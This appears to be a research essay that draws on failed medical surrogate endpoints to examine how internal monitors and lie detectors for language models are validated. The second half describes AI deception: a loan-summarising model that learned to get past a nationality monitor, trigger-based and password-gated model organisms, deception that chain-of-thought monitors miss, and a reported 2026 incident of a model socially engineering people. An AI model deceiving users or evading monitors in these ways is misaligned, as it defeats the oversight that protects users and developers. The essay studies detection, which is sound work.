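One year after randomisation, 95% of the placebo patients and 90% of the drug patients were alive, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). Non-fatal events (fainting, heart failure, further heart attacks and rhythm disturbances) were about equally common in the two groups, so a doctor following patients in the clinic would have had little reason to suspect the drugs. The deaths would not have looked suspicious either, because people who have had a heart attack often die suddenly.

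Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, call the result especially surprising because these patients were at only moderate risk of dying from an arrhythmia. The drugs could therefore prevent only a limited number of deaths, and any harm they did could easily outweigh that benefit.

Moricizine had shown no significant excess of deaths, so the investigators tested it again in a second trial, CAST-II. They enrolled patients with weaker hearts, who had more to gain, and added a placebo group to the initial tryout period. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they stopped this trial early too, because too many patients died in their first two weeks on moricizine and the trial had little chance of showing a long-term benefit. In those two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, against 3 of 660 not taking it. The first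 trial could not have detected such a difference, because its tryout period had no placebo group and patients who died during it were left out of the later comparison with placebo.

Echt and colleagues couldn't explain the deaths. Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995), in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, went back to the data and counted each patient's first episode of apparent ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. These episodes included angina, non-fatal heart attacks, cardiac deaths and cardiac arrests. There were 131 with the drugs and 129 with placebo, but 55 (42%) were fatal in the drug group, against 17 (13%) in the placebo group. The drugs seem to have made episodes much more likely to be fatal without changing how many occurred.

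In *Mechanism of lethal proarrhythmia observed in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, Packer, Munger and colleagues (1997) suggest how this could happen. Flecainide slows electrical signals in the heart. In laboratory studies, adrenaline-like stimulation reversed the drug's effects in healthy tissue but increased the slowing in injured tissue. Signals then travel at very different speeds through neighbouring parts of the heart, and an extra beat can circle back and excite the same tissue repeatedly. On this account, the drugs removed most of the extra beats but made each remaining one more dangerous. Both explanations were proposed after the trial results were known, and Packer and colleagues acknowledge that not all laboratory models had reproduced the lethal rhythms.

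Hsiao and Parast (2026) write in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* that the mistake killed thousands of people before anyone discovered it. Nobody counted those deaths, so any figure is an extrapolation from the trial. But so many people took the drugs that even a much smaller risk than the one in CAST would have led to many deaths.

### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

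Blood carries cholesterol in several kinds of particle, including LDL and HDL. High LDL cholesterol is associated with more heart disease, and high HDL cholesterol with less. According to NEJM Clinician, low HDL remains a risk factor even in patients whose LDL is already low because of statins. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. A cardiologist told MDedge that CETP inhibitors were the most promising class of HDL-raising drugs.

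Pfizer tested torcetrapib in 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease, all of whom also took a statin (Barter et al., *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, 2007). After a year on torcetrapib, HDL had risen by 72.1% and LDL had fallen by 24.9%, so both surrogates had improved. Yet people on torcetrapib had higher rates of major cardiovascular events (hazard ratio 1.25, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44) and death from any cause (hazard ratio 1.58, 1.14 to 2.19). Pfizer had halted the trial when an interim analysis found 82 deaths on torcetrapib and 51 without it.

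Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 points. This may not explain the drug's harm, because patients whose pressure rose more had a lower death rate than those whose pressure rose less, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). The drug also increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt and lose potassium, and the risk of death was higher among patients whose potassium fell the most. Both comparisons are weak evidence because they have the same bias as adjusting for a surrogate measured after treatment. Barter and colleagues could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

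In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues reported a trial of dalcetrapib, a later CETP inhibitor with hardly any effect on blood pressure. Dalcetrapib raised HDL by about a third but made no difference to the rate of cardiovascular events. Torcetrapib therefore probably failed both because raising HDL in this way doesn't seem to protect the heart and because the drug itself did damage.

### Fluoride and bone density

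Women lose bone after menopause, and those with less dense bones have more fractures. Sodium fluoride stimulates bone growth, so it seemed like an obvious treatment. In a trial published in 1990, Riggs and colleagues gave 202 women with osteoporosis calcium plus either fluoride or a placebo.

| | Fluoride | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| New spinal fractures | 163 | 136 |
| Other fractures | 72 | 24 |

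Fluoride increased bone density by 35% in the spine and 12% in the neck of the thigh bone. The difference in spinal fractures was small enough to be due to chance, but other fractures were three times as common with fluoride (p = 0.01). A density scan measures how much mineral a bone contains, not how well the bone is built, and bone that grows under high doses of fluoride can be weak for its density. Fluoride also reduced density in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone, which suggests it strengthened some parts of the skeleton at the expense of others.

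Despite the fluoride trial, the FDA formally qualified bone density as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis trials on 19 December 2025, after an effort that began in 2013, as the Institute for Progress reports. This kind of qualification requires evidence of trial-level association. Bone density was misleading for fluoride but useful for later drugs, most of which slow the loss of normal bone or help the body build it. A new drug that produced brittle bone could still pass a density test.

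### Four ways for a surrogate to fail

Thomas Fleming and David DeMets, two biostatisticians, gathered cases of this kind in a 1996 paper in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the source of the much-quoted warning "a correlate does not a surrogate make". In the ideal case, both the disease and the treatment affect the outcome only through the surrogate. Fleming and DeMets drew four diagrams of how this can fail, which DeMets reproduces in his slides.

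The surrogate may not be on the causal path from the disease to the outcome. For example, patients with serious infections often have a fever, but paracetamol lowers the fever without killing any bacteria. HDL now looks like a surrogate of this type, and extra heartbeats may be one too.

A surrogate can also fail when a disease harms patients in several ways and the treatment acts only on the one that the surrogate reflects. A cancer drug might shrink the original tumour, for example, but leave the cells that have already spread. The benefit is real, but smaller than the surrogate suggests. Such explanations are hard to confirm in a particular case. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* warns that these biological explanations are often speculative, because simpler causes can produce the same data. Healthier patients may do better on both the surrogate and the final outcome, or doctors may change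 a patient's treatment after seeing the surrogate result.

Sometimes a treatment helps patients without changing the surrogate. In chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited disorder, white blood cells can't make the chemicals they need to kill bacteria. Researchers expected interferon gamma to restore this ability. In a trial of 128 patients published in 1991, the drug made no measurable difference to the cells' production of these chemicals, but 14 of the 63 patients who took it had a serious infection, compared with 30 of the 65 on placebo. A trial that measured only the surrogate would have missed this benefit.

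Early changes in a surrogate can also mislead. DeMets describes a trial of tight blood-sugar control in 1,441 people with diabetes, where the surrogate was the number of tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the eye. The early trend went against tight control, but after longer follow-up, tight control clearly reduced loss of vision.

Finally, the treatment may affect the outcome in ways that have nothing to do with the disease. Examples include torcetrapib's effects on blood pressure and aldosterone, and the danger that encainide and flecainide created when the heart was short of blood. Such effects can improve or worsen the outcome, and they are the hardest to anticipate because studying the disease won't reveal them. Like a benefit that bypasses the surrogate, they violate the independence condition in the Prentice criteria.

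Surrogates often fail through several mechanisms at once, and it may never become clear which was responsible. The drug aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The FDA approved it in 2021 on that basis, although several large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow cognitive decline. Three of the agency's advisers resigned in protest, and the manufacturer later withdrew the drug. Amyloid might not cause the decline, it might be only one of several causes, or patients might need treatment much earlier. Whichever explanation is right, the approval was a mistake, because the evidence about the effect of treatment was already unfavourable.

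### The surrogate paradox

The worst of these failures is the surrogate paradox, where a treatment improves the surrogate but harms the patient. This can happen even when the surrogate predicts the patient's outcome well in both groups. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Test result after treatment | Placebo: patients | Placebo: deaths | Drug: patients | Drug: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
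| Normal | 400 | 20 (5%) | 800 | 120 (15%) |
| Abnormal | 600 | 120 (20%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 140 (14%) | 1,000 | 180 (18%) |

In both groups, patients with a normal result have a much lower risk of death, and the drug doubles the number of normal results. If the placebo group's risks had applied to the drug group, there would have been 800 × 5% + 200 × 20% = 80 deaths. Instead there were 180, because the drug also raised every patient's risk by 10 percentage points. Researchers who measured only the test result would have predicted 60 fewer deaths than with placebo, but there were 40 more.

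The paradox can occur even if the drug isn't toxic. Suppose a drug makes a test result normal in 300 mildly ill patients and abnormal in 100 severely ill patients, for a net gain of 200 normal results. If an abnormal result raises a mildly ill patient's risk of death by 1 percentage point and a severely ill patient's by 30 points, the drug prevents 3 deaths and causes 30. The surrogate is on the causal path to death in every patient, but the drug improves it only in the patients whose risk depends on it least.

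Hsiao and Parast describe how statisticians have looked for conditions that rule the paradox out. In 2002 Wang and Taylor gave three that are together sufficient. Let m₁(s) and m₀(s) be the average outcome, with and without treatment, among patients whose surrogate has the value s, and let higher values of both surrogate and outcome be better. The conditions are that m₁(s) never falls as s rises, that treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, and that m₁(s) is at least m₀(s) for every s. It follows that

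E(T | Z = 1) = Σ m₁(s) P(s | Z = 1) ≥ Σ m₁(s) P(s | Z = 0) ≥ Σ m₀(s) P(s | Z = 0) = E(T | Z = 0).

The first inequality uses the conditions on m₁ and on the surrogate's distribution, and the second uses the comparison of m₁ with m₀. In the table, survival among patients with normal results is 95% on placebo and 85% on the drug, so m₁ is below m₀ and the proof does not apply.

These conditions are of limited practical use. A surrogate can fail one of them without causing a paradox. More importantly, researchers can check them only in a completed trial that measured the outcome, when they already know whether the treatment did harm. They need to predict what will happen in the next trial, which measures only the surrogate.

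In 2015, Elliott and colleagues proposed a method to estimate the probability of the surrogate paradox in a new trial from the results of earlier ones. Their method also estimates how much the surrogate must improve for harm to be unlikely. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (2023) extended the method to account for patients' characteristics. Both versions assume that the surrogates and outcomes follow a multivariate normal distribution with linear relationships.

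Hsiao and Parast relax this assumption. They start from several completed studies that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. For each treatment group, they fit a flexible curve that gives the average outcome at each value of the surrogate. A single study's curve can deviate from the average curve, and they estimate the typical size of these deviations from the variation among past studies. For the new study, they draw random curves that deviate by similar amounts, and use them with the observed surrogate values to generate an outcome for every patient. They repeat this many times, for example 500. The "resilience probability" is the share of repetitions in which the treatment does harm, so despite the name, a lower value means a more resilient surrogate.

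For the same improvement in a surrogate, the probability of harm depends on how closely past trials matched their predictions. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the change in the surrogate predicts a gain of 4 percentage points in survival. The probability of harm is about 9% if past trials typically missed their predictions by 3 points (one standard deviation), and about 25% if they missed by 6.

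This approach correctly attributes the uncertainty to how the relationship between surrogate and outcome varies between trials. But it assumes the new trial comes from the same population as the old ones. If none of the earlier drugs had torcetrapib's side effects, the past deviations would be small and the method would give torcetrapib a reassuringly low probability of harm.

### Why HIV viral load held up

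The CD4 count proved an unreliable surrogate in early HIV drug trials. It was an obvious choice because HIV destroys CD4 cells, which coordinate the immune response, and patients develop AIDS when too few are left. DeMets describes a trial that compared didanosine with zalcitabine in 467 patients who couldn't tolerate the standard drug. After two months, CD4 counts favoured didanosine by about 20 cells (p = 0.009). Yet 100 patients on didanosine died, against 88 on zalcitabine (p = 0.07), and nearly equal numbers in the two groups developed AIDS or died.

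Viral load, the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood, was a much better surrogate. By 1997 a group of government, academic and company scientists had pooled trials with more than 5,000 patients. Patients whose viral load fell further in the first 24 weeks of treatment were less likely to develop AIDS or die. This held across different drugs and stages of the disease. Also in 1997, Hammer and colleagues reported a trial in 1,156 patients that tested adding a third drug, indinavir, to a standard pair. The third drug suppressed the virus far more often and cut the rate of AIDS or death from 11% to 6%. The FDA later accepted viral load as a basis for full approval, so researchers no longer had to wait for patients to fall ill before completing a trial.

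Viral load avoids most of the problems in Fleming and DeMets's diagrams. The virus causes the disease, so viral load is on the causal path, and nearly all the damage from HIV depends on the virus continuing to multiply. The drugs work by stopping it from multiplying, so little of their benefit can bypass the surrogate. CD4 count is a step further along that path, and a modest rise in the number of cells doesn't guarantee that they work properly or that the virus is under control.

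Measuring viral load can't rule out side effects from the drug. Stavudine suppressed HIV well, but it also damaged nerves and caused disfiguring loss of fat, and in 2009 the World Health Organization advised countries to phase it out. Researchers have to watch for side effects however good the surrogate is. Untreated HIV was so deadly that the benefit of suppressing the virus outweighed most side effects, whereas the patients in CAST had a much lower risk to begin with.

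Hsiao and Parast give another example of surrogates that worked, from the leukaemia drug imatinib. The FDA first approved it because it improved patients' blood counts and reduced the number of cells with an abnormal chromosome. Longer studies later confirmed that it prolonged survival. Here too, the drug acts directly on the cause of the disease, an abnormal protein that the chromosome produces.

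Famous cases can't show how often surrogates fail, since people remember the disasters and the triumphs. A 2024 review cited by the Institute for Progress covered 37 surrogates used for chronic diseases other than cancer. Of these, 22 had no published meta-analysis relating treatment effects on the surrogate to effects on patients, and only 3 of the other 15 showed consistently strong associations. The FDA has withdrawn accelerated approval for 31 cancer drugs, 25 of them since 2020 (Li and Wei, 2026, *SurroPilot*). A surrogate's validity can also vary between diseases. The time until a cancer progresses predicts survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer, where drugs approved on that basis, such as bevacizumab, later turned out not to prolong life.

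### Questions to ask of a surrogate target

Each of Fleming and DeMets's mechanisms suggests a question about a surrogate target for an internal monitor. Applying the mechanisms to monitors is an extrapolation from drugs, and the examples are hypothetical.

- Is the surrogate part of how the model comes to give a false answer, or does it only accompany false answers? Hedging phrases may go along with errors, but training a model to stop hedging wouldn't make it any more accurate, just as paracetamol doesn't cure an infection.
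- What other routes lead to the same outcome? A model can be wrong because it is guessing or because it has confidently learned a misconception. If a search tool eliminated the guesses and left the misconceptions, a fall in the model's uncertainty would overstate the improvement.
- Can a shift change how truthful the model is without moving the surrogate? A label that records an instruction to lie has this weakness if a persona or an incentive can make the model lie when nobody has told it to.
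- Could the shift affect the surrogate and the truthfulness of the answers separately, and in opposite directions? Fine-tuning that rewards a confident manner might make a model less uncertain and also teach it to guess, which would be a surrogate paradox. Some lie-detection probes have gone wrong in a comparable way, scoring true answers above false ones once the model adopts a persona.

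## Deciding which outcome the monitor should detect

The trial of heart-rhythm drugs could give a clear answer because deaths are easy to record. The outcome for an internal monitor is less clear because researchers use words such as "lie" and "deception" for several different things, and a label that is correct for one can be wrong for another.

### One answer, three outcomes

In an example from Hopkins and colleagues, the system prompt makes a model a drug company's spokesperson. According to the prompt, the company recalled a painkiller because of possible contamination, but the spokesperson's manager would rather talk about a packaging defect. When a customer asks why the recall happened, the model answers that a packaging defect triggered it.

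This statement is false because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. It is also a lie if the model believes it is false, and strategic deception if the model says it to mislead the customer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome.

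The model gives the same answer in each of these invented variations:

| Situation | False? | Believed false? | Meant to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has seen only an early memo that wrongly blames the packaging | Yes | No | No |
| The model knows about the contamination, and the user has asked it to play a spokesperson in a training exercise | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model knows about the contamination and wants the customer to keep buying | Yes | Yes | Yes |
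| The model wrongly believes there was contamination and wants the customer to keep buying | No | Yes | Yes |

A model can also deceive without saying anything it believes to be false. For example, "Inspectors found a defect in the packaging" might be true and still mislead a customer. A lie detector could miss this kind of deception because, as Hopkins and colleagues point out, it scores only assertions.

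A developer who wants to catch lies but labels answers by correctness is therefore using a surrogate target. Suppose 2% of false answers are lies under an ordinary prompt, and 60% are lies under a prompt that rewards misleading the user. The label "false" then fails the independence condition in the Prentice criteria, because the probability that a false answer is a lie depends on the prompt. A label for lies is also a surrogate if the developer wants to catch strategic deception, since it would include the training exercise.

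*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, criticises developers for mixing up these outcomes. It defines a model as accurate when its belief matches the truth, and as lying when its response differs from its belief. A more capable model can score higher on an accuracy test just because it knows more, even if it lies as often as a less capable one.

### What each label requires

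To label an answer as false, a developer needs a reference answer or a judge. Von Klinski and colleagues had a language model judge the answers, then one of the researchers checked every question and label by hand. High agreement between a judge and human annotators doesn't guarantee good labels. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) examined a set of deception tests with a reported agreement of 97.1% and found that 18% of the scenarios lacked the facts needed to decide what was true.

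Labelling a statement as a lie also requires evidence of what the model believes. *How to catch an AI liar*, an early study of lie detection, counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly under ordinary prompts, which excludes honest mistakes. Later work usually takes a model's belief to be whatever it asserts consistently when it has no reason to lie. A lie-detection competition described in EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* established beliefs this way, by asking the model the same question several times.

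If a model is asked a question only once, a random change in its answer can be mislabelled as a lie. Hopkins and colleagues first counted a model as sycophantic if it changed its answer to agree with the user. But a hint from the user sometimes changes the answer at random, in either direction, so this rule also counted random changes that happened to match the user's view. The problem was worst for "self-sycophancy", where a model judges a message differently because it seems to be the model's own. A second model, GPT-5, reviewed these labels and judged 46% of them unstable. GPT-5's own judgments matched a human annotator's on all ten sycophancy examples, but on only six of ten in the games category.

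The wording of an answer may not show whether it is a lie. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied hazardous questions to which a model sometimes replied "I do not know the answer." For Llama 3.3 70B, 78 of these replies were lies and 112 were honest, and only evidence of what the model knew could distinguish the two. Across all replies, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, so a rule that flagged every denial had an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. The same rule would score 0.5 on the identical replies because it would flag all of them.

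A labelling procedure can also check the wrong statement. Smith and colleagues describe a MASK scenario in which a visitor asks whether the staff of a church know about any rodents there. The model admitted that the staff knew, but invented reassuring details, such as a claim that the animals never came near the sanctuary. MASK's procedure labelled the response honest because it checked only whether the model admitted that the staff knew.

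Identifying strategic deception requires evidence of purpose, so researchers have to find out what the model would have done in other circumstances. In the recall example, they could tell the model that the customer has already read the contamination report. A model that was strategically deceiving the customer would then have a reason to change its story, whereas one repeating a learned line would probably give the same answer.

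### Why strategic deception is hard to label

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. They borrow a distinction from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators without doing anything, and an opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the other players will think, and is the only one of the three who deceives strategically.

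Most deceptive behaviour in language models could be closer to an automatic response, like an opossum playing dead, than to a plan. Smith and colleagues call this conditioned deception, and one of their examples is a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. They also discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to conceal its bias or just acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think habit is more likely, given how narrow the training was. The difference matters for an internal monitor because a plan and a habit may have little in common inside the model, so a detector that works on one could miss the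 other.

Role-play is another difficulty. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent, and the president asks whether some classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, then assured the president that the documents were safe. MASK counts this as dishonest, but a novelist who writes dialogue for a liar isn't trying to fool the reader. When the researchers asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like this, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, a guess it rarely made about prompts from real products. This only suggests that Gemini saw the scenarios as unrealistic when it responded to them, because a model might not consider whether a scenario is realistic until somebody asks.

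They found a clearer case in a test where the user claims to be making a bioweapon and asks the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong answer and then explained that it had done so on purpose. Gemma apparently knew its answer was false, but it was hardly trying to deceive anyone.

A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. If Gemini still believed that it was Gemini, every claim to be Qwen was a lie. Yet it kept the new identity under questioning, and gave it up only in response to convincing evidence or prompts resembling jailbreaks (attempts to override a model's instructions). When the system prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", telling the model to stop role-playing was enough. Smith and colleagues conclude that the first prompt had changed Gemini's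 belief about itself. The comparison doesn't prove this, since an instruction to pretend already implies another identity to return to. But it shows that researchers can't assume a belief measured under one prompt persists under another.

### Five attempted workarounds

Smith and colleagues examined five ways around these problems. They consider them useful but insufficient.

The most direct option is to ignore intent and detect known falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. These are much easier to produce than strategic deception, and an auditor could ask a suspect model follow-up questions and check whether its answers contain any. But this still requires knowing what the model believes. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may know that its answer is false, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. It is also unclear whether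 a line spoken by a fictional character should count as false.

A developer could instead take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, labeling it deceptive is fairly safe, but the same method labels a model honest if it deceives without writing this down. A monitor trained on these labels may learn to detect only deception that the model writes down. Future models might reason in code or without words, or manage complex deception with no written reasoning.

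Fine-tuning gives researchers more control. They can train a model on invented documents until it seems to believe something false, and can also train it to lie. This produces a model organism, a model given a behaviour so that researchers can test detectors on it. However, this training does not always implant the intended belief, so researchers still have to check whether the model holds it. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they remove much of the evidence they need for that check.

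Another option is to study models doing real tasks, where their actions can contradict what they say. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about this, although a model's behavior has more possible explanations in a complicated setting. In 2025, they thought it possible that the models of the time never deceived strategically in natural settings. That is harder to maintain now. Von Klinski and colleagues cite a report on a 2026 security incident in which a model used social engineering on real people to advance its objectives.

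Finally, Smith and colleagues don't rule out that a detector trained on simple lies might work on strategic ones. They object that nobody could show that it had worked, and a developer would need such evidence before doing anything as disruptive as pausing a deployment because of an alarm.

### The persona's belief or the default belief

If a model playing a flat-earther insists that the Earth is flat, it contradicts what it would normally say but says what its character believes. Whether the statement is a lie depends on whether it is judged against the model's beliefs or the character's.

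Von Klinski and colleagues use the default belief, the answer the ordinary assistant gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They measured it by asking the assistant each question five times, with some randomness in the sampling. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a falsehood can mislead a user whether or not the model was in character.

There is also a case for detecting the persona's belief. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a language model to an author and the assistant to one of its characters. They think it makes more sense to attribute beliefs to the characters than to the model. On this view, the default belief is just the belief of one prominent character. But Al Zami and colleagues, citing the same work, suggest that a model could deceive the user without any persona lying, by switching to a persona that doesn't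 know the answer.

When the role comes from a prompt, evidence from inside models favours the default belief as the monitor's target. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), models played historical figures such as Darwin, who held beliefs that science has since rejected. Prompts and light fine-tuning changed what the models said much more than the readings of a truth probe. One model fine-tuned to play Darwin asserted that light travels through the "luminiferous aether", then largely withdrew the claim when challenged.

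Heavier training had a deeper effect. Some models behave badly in general after training on a narrow harmful task, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues found that these models defended their false claims about half the time, and that the probe rated many of those claims as closer to true. They acknowledge that the probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. If the training did change the models' beliefs, a contradiction between the old model and the new one is not evidence that the new one is lying.

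Any belief-based monitor can miss harmful behaviour that the model believes is right. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares a "liar" that conceals its aims with a "fanatic" that regards its harmful behaviour as right. One of its probes detected the liar 100% of the time and the fanatic 0%. By a belief-based definition, the probe made no mistake, because the fanatic meant what it said. An operator who wants protection from harmful or false output would need to train and test the monitor on a different outcome.

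Cooney and colleagues use a stricter definition of lying than one based on the model's default belief. They require the model to know that it is lying in the same context where it lies, so a contradictory belief in another context isn't enough. Their definition suits a monitor meant to detect concealment, since the activations of a model that sincerely holds its persona's belief may contain no concealment to detect. The default belief suits a monitor meant to protect users from claims that the assistant would normally reject.

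On some datasets, the choice of definition also makes no difference. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question on which the default answer was wrong. In the remaining questions, an answer contradicts the default belief exactly when it is false, so their results can't show whether a probe detects lies or falsehoods. Separating the two would require questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong.

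### Why verifying a hidden belief is circular

To test a lie detector, researchers have to show that a model believes something other than what it says. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build tests only from lies that some method already detects in at least one setting.

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the lies that leave a trace in the model's written reasoning and 10% of those that don't. If researchers verify lies by reading the reasoning, every lie in their test leaves a trace, and the monitor catches 90% of them. But if half of the lies in real use leave no trace, the monitor will catch only 50% of all lies there, and no test built this way could reveal the difference.

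Other evidence of a model's beliefs also has weaknesses. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* points out that we can infer what people believe from what they do, such as which shares they buy, while a language model's behaviour consists mostly of text. Researchers can look for the belief in the model's activations, but then they are checking one internal lie detector against another. They can also infer the belief from how they trained the model, but Smith and colleagues cite a study by Slocum and others in which training instilled the intended belief only in some cases.

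A model organism from the research group FAR.AI shows how much room there is to disagree. The model uses the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a physics question, and denies having this goal unless the user supplies a password. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) argues that the model "knows" its goal because it can reveal that goal. Cooney and colleagues are wary of most models that respond to passwords, because such models may simply have learned different replies for different inputs.

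Cooney and colleagues tried to meet a higher standard. They trained some models to believe that the user was a particular gender, female or male, and to deny knowing it. They then tested the models on tasks they had not seen in training. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should use feminine forms when it translates "I went to the bakery" into French. The version based on Qwen 3.6 27B assumed the intended gender 78% of the time. An earlier model organism from another team, trained to believe that the user was female, assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

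This is better evidence of belief than most model organisms offer. But Cooney and colleagues also discarded any response whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the belief. This favoured a detector that reads the chain of thought, the only one of their four that still performed well on these models.

### An outcome that nobody can label

All the medical tests for surrogates require data on the outcome, T, and even the correction for a biased AI surrogate needs a few outcomes from treated patients. If nobody can label strategic deception, a surrogate for it can't pass any of these tests, however well it predicts something else.

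Developers can check it against a more convenient outcome, such as lies told on instruction. Medicine does something similar when it validates residual disease in myeloma against progression-free survival, which is itself a surrogate. But good associations don't necessarily add up along a chain. Let S be the surrogate target, U the lies that researchers can label, and T strategic deception. If r_SU is the correlation between the effects of shifts on S and on U, and r_UT is the same for U and T, the correlation between S and T can lie anywhere in the range

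r_SU × r_UT ± √((1 − r_SU²)(1 − r_UT²)).

If both correlations are 0.8, the range is 0.28 to 1. If both are 0.7, it is −0.02 to 1, so the surrogate could be useless. And r_UT is unknown, because estimating it would require labels for T.

This problem largely doesn't affect factual errors. It affects lies about well-known facts to an intermediate degree, because there is usually good evidence of what the model would say without pressure.

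### Modest and high-confidence uses

A monitor can be useful even if it is imperfect and doesn't detect lies specifically. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be one of many auditing tools, even if it responds to something merely correlated with lying, such as misbehaviour in general. The strong hope is that it can support claims like "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a certain harmful goal".

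The weak hope is easier to satisfy, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 1% of a model's responses are deceptive, and a monitor flags 60% of those and 5% of the rest. About 11% of the flagged responses will be deceptive. A flag is therefore far from proof of deception, but reviewers who check flagged responses will find deception about eleven times as often as if they picked responses at random. They can also investigate each flagged response by other means, so they will discover if the monitor is mostly detecting something harmless.

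Now suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal. The model denies it, and the monitor raises no alarm. For this to lower the auditor's estimate below 5%, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would have to catch at least 79% of such denials by models that really have the goal. Nobody has the examples needed to measure that rate, and the auditor has no alarm to investigate.

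Achieving the strong hope would be extremely valuable. FAR.AI's researchers argue that developers can't trust safety evaluations without reliable lie detection, because a misaligned model could deceive its evaluators. Cooney and colleagues add that the most dangerous models may need to be aware of their goals across many situations, so evidence about a model's beliefs could reveal more than a few samples of its behaviour would. They still think the strong hope is far beyond current methods, but they consider the weak hope plausible.

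Gupta and colleagues recommend matching the evidence to the claim. A developer who has tested a monitor only on lies the model was told to tell can claim that it detects such lies, and can reasonably use it to choose which conversations people should review. The same test would not justify declaring a model honest when the monitor raises no alarm.

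## When an indirect target can transfer better than the outcome itself

Suppose a developer can label a model's answers as right or wrong and wants a monitor that catches the wrong ones. After a distribution shift, a monitor trained on a surrogate target can do better than one trained on those labels, provided that it can still detect the surrogate and that the surrogate still correlates with wrong answers. A short formula shows how accurate the detection and how strong the correlation must be.

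### The product formula

Let M mean that the monitor flags an answer, S that the surrogate is present (for example, that the model is uncertain), and T that the answer is wrong. The difference P(M | T) − P(M | not T) is the monitor's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect monitor, 0 for a useless one, and negative for one that flags correct answers more often than wrong ones. Balanced accuracy is half this difference plus 0.5.

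Assume that M carries no information about T beyond S. A wrong answer either has the surrogate or lacks it, so

P(M | T) = P(M | S) P(S | T) + P(M | not S) [1 − P(S | T)].

The same equation holds for right answers, with "not T" in place of T. Subtracting one from the other gives

P(M | T) − P(M | not T) = [P(M | S) − P(M | not S)] × [P(S | T) − P(S | not T)].

The first bracket, the reading, measures how well the monitor detects the surrogate. The second bracket, the link, measures how well the surrogate separates wrong answers from right ones. The indirect route works better if, after the shift, the product of the reading and the link exceeds the direct probe's difference.

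The numbers in this table are invented.

| Conditions | Reading | Link | Indirect probe (reading × link) | Direct probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| After a shift | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| After a shift that weakens the link | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| After a shift that reverses the link | 0.60 | −0.30 | −0.18 | 0.20 |

A reading of 0.60 could mean that the monitor flags 75% of uncertain answers and 15% of confident ones. A link of 0.70 could mean that the model is uncertain about 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. The monitor would then catch 63% of wrong answers and flag 21% of right ones, a difference of 0.42.

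The direct probe is better in training, so a developer who compared the two on held-out training data would choose it and get the worse monitor after the shift. But the indirect probe keeps its advantage only while the link stays above 0.20 / 0.60, or about 0.33. If the link turns negative, the indirect probe's scores point the wrong way, and reading the surrogate more accurately makes the monitor worse.

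Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, derive a similar result for AUROC in their study of mislabelled training data. Adapted to monitors, it becomes

AUROC for T − 0.5 = link × (AUROC for S − 0.5).

A monitor that detects uncertainty with an AUROC of 0.90 would detect errors with an AUROC of 0.78 if the link were 0.70, but only 0.54 if it were 0.10.

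### When the monitor picks up more than the surrogate

A probe may well respond to something about wrong answers besides the surrogate. The formula then gains a term:

P(M | T) − P(M | not T) = reading × link + extra.

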